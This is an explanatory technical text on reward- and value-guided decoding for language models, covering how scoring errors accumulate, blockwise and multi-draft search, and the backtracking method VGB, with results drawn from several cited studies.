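| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length, but the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. The distance therefore grows roughly as ε times that square root until it nears its maximum of 1. Every response still obeys the rule because c always gets a score of zero, so a compliance check would find nothing wrong.

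Few users would mind if a and b were equally good phrasings. But if a were a slightly more old-fashioned word than b, the lighthouse keeper's replies would gradually fill with old-fashioned words.

### Scores that arrive one token late

In the second example, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the share of 1s in the response, and with the chosen penalty for leaving the base model, exact guidance writes a 1 with probability 0.73. The scorer gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter, so its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86. But both candidates for the next token get the same score, which renormalising removes, so the program writes 1s only half the time, just as the base model does without guidance.

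Real scorers can lag because some evidence is easier to read later in the sequence. Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks to score strings made of four-bit or five-bit blocks. The last bit of each block records whether the other bits contain an odd number of 1s, and a string succeeds if all of these last bits are 0. The next-to-last bit therefore decides the outcome of the block. The networks learned to use the last bit much sooner than they learned to compute it from the earlier bits. Until they learn to compute it, token-level guidance can only pick each deciding bit at random, and it would get ten blocks in a row right about one time in 1,000.

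Words that span several tokens can cause the same delay. If a scorer penalises "phone" only after ruling out "phonetics", every candidate already follows "phone", so they all get the same penalty and their relative scores don't change.

### When errors do not build up

The errors in the first example build up because the scores are inconsistent with one another. With exact values, a prefix's value always equals the average of the values over the possible next letters, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scorer's value after an a is 1.1 times the true one, but the weighted average of its values over the next letters is 1.05 times the current prefix's true value. Relative to the correct probability of a response, each a it contains therefore multiplies its probability by 1.1/1.05 = 1.048, and each b multiplies it by 1/1.05 = 0.952. The section on computing the exact signal describes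 the same kind of mismatch in Ctrl-G's estimates.

If every score equals the average of the scores one token later, the intermediate errors cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance then has an upper bound that depends on the largest error in the scores, not on the sequence length. For errors of up to 10 percent, the bound is about 0.44.

Scores with this property are exact for some other target, such as a judge who gives 1.1 to compliant responses that end in *a* and 1 to those that end in *b*. Guidance would then produce *a* 52.4 percent of the time at the last position and 50 percent of the time everywhere else, and the distance would be 0.024 for responses of any length.

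Errors build up unless the scores are consistent and stay close to the true values until the end of the response. Being exact for some target is not enough, because every guidance rule is exact for some target. The rule in the first example, for instance, is exact for a judge who scores 1,000 a's 1.1^1000 times as high as 1,000 b's.

DPO's token rewards are automatically consistent when they guide the model that DPO started from, because they are ratios of two models' next-token probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that such rewards guide individual tokens better than scores from a separately trained network. They add that consistent scores may be harder to learn.

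### Misleading openings and excessive guidance

A scorer may underrate a good response just because the text breaks off mid-word. For example, "The keeper lit the lan" might score below "The keeper lit the fire", although "lan" is about to become "lantern". Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, which studies models that describe images.

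An opening can also look good but make a good ending impossible. With 12 words left, "There are three main types of vaccine" is clear and relevant, but the remaining five words cannot explain all three types. In a test on matching brackets, Rohatgi and colleagues recorded where token-level guidance first made a valid ending impossible. This often happened between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens, and the average score fell quickly afterwards. The mistake was therefore visible in the scores well before the end, but a program that only adds tokens could not go back and correct it.

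The reverse problem is an opening that scores poorly but is needed later. A story's ending may depend on an ordinary supper in its opening, though a scorer might give a higher score to an opening with a storm. Keeping more prefixes may not help. The section on exact signals describes a case where the better opening has half the average value of the other. In that case, a program writing 40-token responses loses the better opening even if it keeps the 524,288 highest-scoring prefixes at every step.

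Finally, guidance can favour outputs that score well because of what the scorer gets wrong or leaves out. Mañas and colleagues built a recall score that rewards an image description for naming objects in the image but does not penalise invented ones. When they guided LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, with this score alone, recall rose from 81.3 to 85.2 percent, but the share of named objects that weren't in the image also rose, from 15.1 to 24.2 percent.

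Stronger guidance also amplifies ordinary errors. In the example with three letters, raising the scores to the fifth power would turn the 10 percent error into a 61 percent one. At 100 letters, the total variation distance would rise from 0.19 to 0.76. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to a KL divergence below 10 because models show clear signs of overfitting to the scorer beyond that. When they guided replies by a score for helpfulness and harmlessness, they also got longer replies. A length penalty corrected this, but the replies then beat the base model's less often.

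Weaker guidance is the cheapest defence, since it needs no extra computation. But it also reduces the influence of the scores that are right.

### Scoring blocks and sentences

Blockwise Controlled Decoding, introduced in the first section, samples K blocks of tokens at each step and keeps the one with the best score. A one-token delay in the score matters much less here, because the score still reflects every token in the block except the last.

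Longer blocks also give errors fewer chances to add up. Suppose the program in the three-letter example chose among ten-letter blocks in proportion to their scores. Only the last letter of each block would be biased, so at 1,000 letters the total variation distance would fall from 0.55 to 0.19. But only 1.7 percent of ten-letter blocks contain no c, so the program would have to generate about 58 candidates for each compliant block. As blocks get longer, both the reliability of the method and the computation it requires get closer to those of best-of-N.

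Mudgal and colleagues' method always keeps the highest-scoring block, so a small error can decide a close choice. Between two compliant blocks, it would always prefer one ending in a to one ending in b. Fewer choices still limit how far the output can move from the base model. The KL divergence is at most

(number of blocks) × (ln K − (K − 1)/K)

With K = 6, the limit is 0.96 per block. For a 128-token response, it totals 3.8 with 32-token blocks and 123 with single-token blocks, although the actual divergence may be much lower.

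In Mudgal and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing among blocks of tokens improved results substantially, which adjusting single tokens had not done. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They tested blocks of up to 32 tokens, because longer ones would lose the savings over best-of-N. Best-of-N still did better than choosing among blocks, both in these tests and in summarisation.

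With eight candidates per block (K = 8), the program generates about eight times as much text as the user sees, but the user waits for only one block at a time. Starting from a model already trained with DPO reduces the computation needed, because eight candidates per block then worked about as well as 32 with the original model.

Mañas and colleagues score the text only at the end of a sentence, which avoids scoring half-finished words. Their program samples 30 possible next sentences, keeps the best, and continues from there. When a reward model for avoiding invented objects guided LLaVA-1.5, the share of named objects that weren't in the image fell from 15.1 to 4.5 percent, but recall also fell, from 81.3 to 76.0 percent. Weighting this score and the recall score equally gave 5.3 percent invented objects and 78.6 percent recall. Combining the two scores, which have opposite weaknesses,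 prevented most of the damage that the recall score did alone.

Sentence endings probably also suit a reward model trained on whole responses, as theirs was, because an image description that stops after a full sentence looks much like a short finished one. But neither blocks nor sentences help when an opening leads to a bad result much later, because the program never changes a block after choosing it.

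### Keeping several drafts

A program can delay the decision by writing several drafts in parallel. In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models, a "twist" is a learned prefix score. The program adds a token to each of K drafts, usually with token-level guidance. It then weights each draft and draws K drafts at random in proportion to weight. It may draw the same draft more than once, so promising drafts get copied and others disappear.

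If v(s) is the estimated value of a draft s before the new token, its weight is

Σ p(t | s) × v(s + t) / v(s)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. This ratio measures the mismatch that makes errors build up. In the three-letter example, a draft whose latest letter is a gets a weight of 1.05/1.1 = 0.955, and one whose latest letter is b gets 1.05. Token-level guidance writes too many a's, and the weights remove drafts with too many of them. The program doesn't need the true values for this correction, because it only compares the scorer's estimates with one another.

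The method also corrects the one-token delay by using the late scores to decide which drafts to keep, although they don't help choose the next token. A draft that has just added a 1 gets a weight of 1.46 and one that has just added a 0 gets 0.54, so the program is 2.7 times as likely to keep the first.

At the last token, the judge's score for the finished response replaces the estimate. With enough drafts, the output therefore approaches the exact distribution even if the earlier scores were inaccurate, as long as they did not rule out good drafts. The program needs more drafts if those scores are poor, or if it adds tokens without guidance and uses the scores only for the weights.

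An opening with a low early score is more likely to survive here than under a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring drafts. In the 40-token case above, exact scores would leave the needed opening in about a third of the drafts on average. But repeated copying can leave every draft with the same opening, including any mistake in it.

The main drawback is that the method must write K drafts for every response. Zhao and colleagues used it to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, fill gaps in text, and find undesirable outputs. Dang and colleagues' method for JSON function calls copies and drops drafts in a similar way. Rohatgi and colleagues note that such methods have no general guarantee when computation is limited.

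### Searching over long blocks

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines blocks with several drafts for long mathematical solutions. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on 2.5 million reasoning traces, which they made by cutting existing solutions at random points and having a small DeepSeek model finish them. The scorer estimates the chance that the DeepSeek model will reach the right answer from a given prefix.

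With a budget of 256, the search keeps 128 partial solutions. It extends each one in two different ways, adding up to 4,096 tokens each time, and keeps the 128 highest-scoring results. For large budgets, it splits the solutions into separate searches to keep them more varied. At the end, it chooses the answer by a vote weighted by each solution's score.

The table shows average accuracy on four competitions from 2024 and 2025, with the small DeepSeek model writing the solutions.

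| Method, with a budget of 256 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the scorer, without search | 43.2% |
| Value-Guided Search | 45.7% |

More than half of the gain comes from scoring finished solutions, which doesn't require prefix scores. The search adds another 2.5 points, and accuracy fell when blocks were chosen at random instead of by score, so the prefix scores help. But the search had no clear benefit when the program returned the single highest-scoring solution instead of taking a vote. Voting makes the result depend less on any one draft with an inflated score.

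The researchers tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on one of the competitions, and blocks of 4,096 gave the highest accuracy at every budget. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, so with blocks that size the program typically chose only two or three times per solution, which is far from token-level guidance.

Nearly all the computation went into writing the equivalent of 256 solutions to each problem. Scoring was so infrequent that it added less than 1 percent. The search can still use less computation than ordinary voting, because it needs fewer solutions to reach the same accuracy.

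The scorer helped less with stronger models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the search reached 56.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50.5 percent for ordinary voting. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the search reached 61.0 percent and voting 59.6 percent, and on one of the four competitions the search did worse than voting, at 59.6 percent compared with 67.0 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's solutions differed too much from those the scorer was trained on, and they recommend training a new scorer for more capable models.

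### Deleting tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' own method, VGB, can go back and remove tokens. From a prefix s, the program either deletes the latest token or adds a new one. It chooses at random in proportion to these weights:

- delete the latest token: v(s)
- add token t: p(t | s) × v(s + t)

With exact values, the weights for adding tokens sum to v(s), so the program deletes half the time. Errors in the estimates change this rate. In the three-letter example, the deletion rate is 51.2 percent for an a and 48.8 percent for a b, which offsets the program's tendency to write too many a's. In the example with late scores, the rate is 65 percent for a 0 and only 41 percent for a 1.

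This leads to the right distribution because, in the long run, the program moves from a prefix to any one-token extension as often as it moves back. How often it does so depends on the extension's base probability times its score. A finished response connects only to the prefix one token shorter, so the program reaches it in proportion to the response's base probability times its final score. Errors in earlier scores do not affect that proportion.

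The method generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them. It uses prefix values in place of these counts.

The guarantee requires exact scores for finished responses and estimates within a fixed factor of the true values for every prefix. The output can then come as close to the exact distribution as desired. But the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the response's length, or with its square in an improved version, whereas ordinary decoding takes one step per token. If the final scores are also estimates, the output can't become exact, but errors still don't build up with length. A second theorem requires only a limit on the average error over responses from the exact distribution, but it guarantees only that most of those responses keep a reasonable chance of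 appearing.

In their experiments, the researchers stopped the program as soon as it reached a finished response. This saves time, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

The bracket test used a small language model trained on balanced strings in which 80 percent of the brackets were square. The model then had to complete strings that began with only round brackets. It had rarely seen such text and usually failed. The table is based on 3,000 completions from each guided method, with no check of the finished string to correct mistakes. A step is a token added or deleted for VGB, and a candidate token for the block methods.

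| Method | Steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Sampling among 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always keeping the best candidate was slightly more accurate than VGB but produced only 18 different correct completions. The version of VGB with momentum is less likely to keep switching between adding and deleting, so it needs far fewer steps.

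Rohatgi and colleagues also let the methods check the finished string, and compared the positions of opening brackets in the outputs with those in the base model's correct completions. VGB's positions were closer than those from token-level guidance for all 12 beginnings they tried, but the version with momentum was no closer. For ten of the 12, VGB also took fewer steps than generating whole completions until one was correct.

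The Python test was closer to practical use. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a test case for a function that adds an item to a list. Both methods checked the finished text, so all 1,000 outputs from each were valid. List lengths in VGB's test cases were closer to those in the base model's valid outputs, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for token-level guidance. The two methods were about equally accurate on item types, and their shares of distinct outputs were almost the same, at 37.4 and 37.0 percent.

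In another Python experiment, VGB lost its accuracy advantage when the scorer used only the base model's hidden state at the latest token, but kept it when the scorer averaged the hidden states of all tokens so far. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that the latest hidden state mostly reflects recent tokens. A scorer that uses it alone may miss an earlier mistake, which would make VGB less likely to go back.

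VGB can also work without a trained scorer. In another test, the same model had to write text without the letter "e". Masking blocked every token containing the letter, and one result included the word "hamburgars". VGB instead gave each prefix without an "e" a value of α raised to the number of tokens left, with α fixed below 1. The ratio of the weight for deleting a token to the total weight for adding one is then α divided by the base model's probability of avoiding "e" at the next token. With α = 0.3, VGB deletes 25 percent of the time if that probability is 0.9, but 86 percent of the time if it is 0.05. It therefore tends to back out of a word that it can't spell correctly without an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's text more coherent than the masked text.

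Unlike the other methods, VGB can abandon an opening that turned out badly and return to one it had left earlier. It can't take back words the user has already read, so the software would have to withhold the response until it was finished.

### When the scores hold no evidence

All of these methods need scores that eventually show which drafts are better. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the scores never do. Suppose a response has 40 tokens, each 0 or 1. The first 20 must all be 0, and one pattern in the last 20 has a much higher true score than any other. Exact guidance would produce that pattern about half the time. But the scorer rates every pattern in the second half the same, so a program that relies on it can do no better than guess. For at least one possible pattern, its chance of success is at most about one in a million.

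The scorer still looks almost perfect on the base model's own text. Only about one in a million of the base model's responses starts with 20 zeros, so the error hardly affects the average. Testing a scorer only on ordinary responses can therefore miss errors that matter under guidance.

A judge that recognises the right pattern in a finished response helps only if the program can make enough attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, without useful prefix scores, the number of finished responses a program must check can grow exponentially with their length. Keeping several drafts or deleting tokens doesn't avoid this search.

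Early scores mislead decoding when one continuation is much better than another but the scorer can't distinguish them. More computation helps only if the program reaches a point where the scores or the final judge can. Uncertainty about the outcome is not itself a problem. If a prefix leads to compliance half the time, 0.5 is its exact value, and guidance can be applied later, when the choice of token makes a difference.
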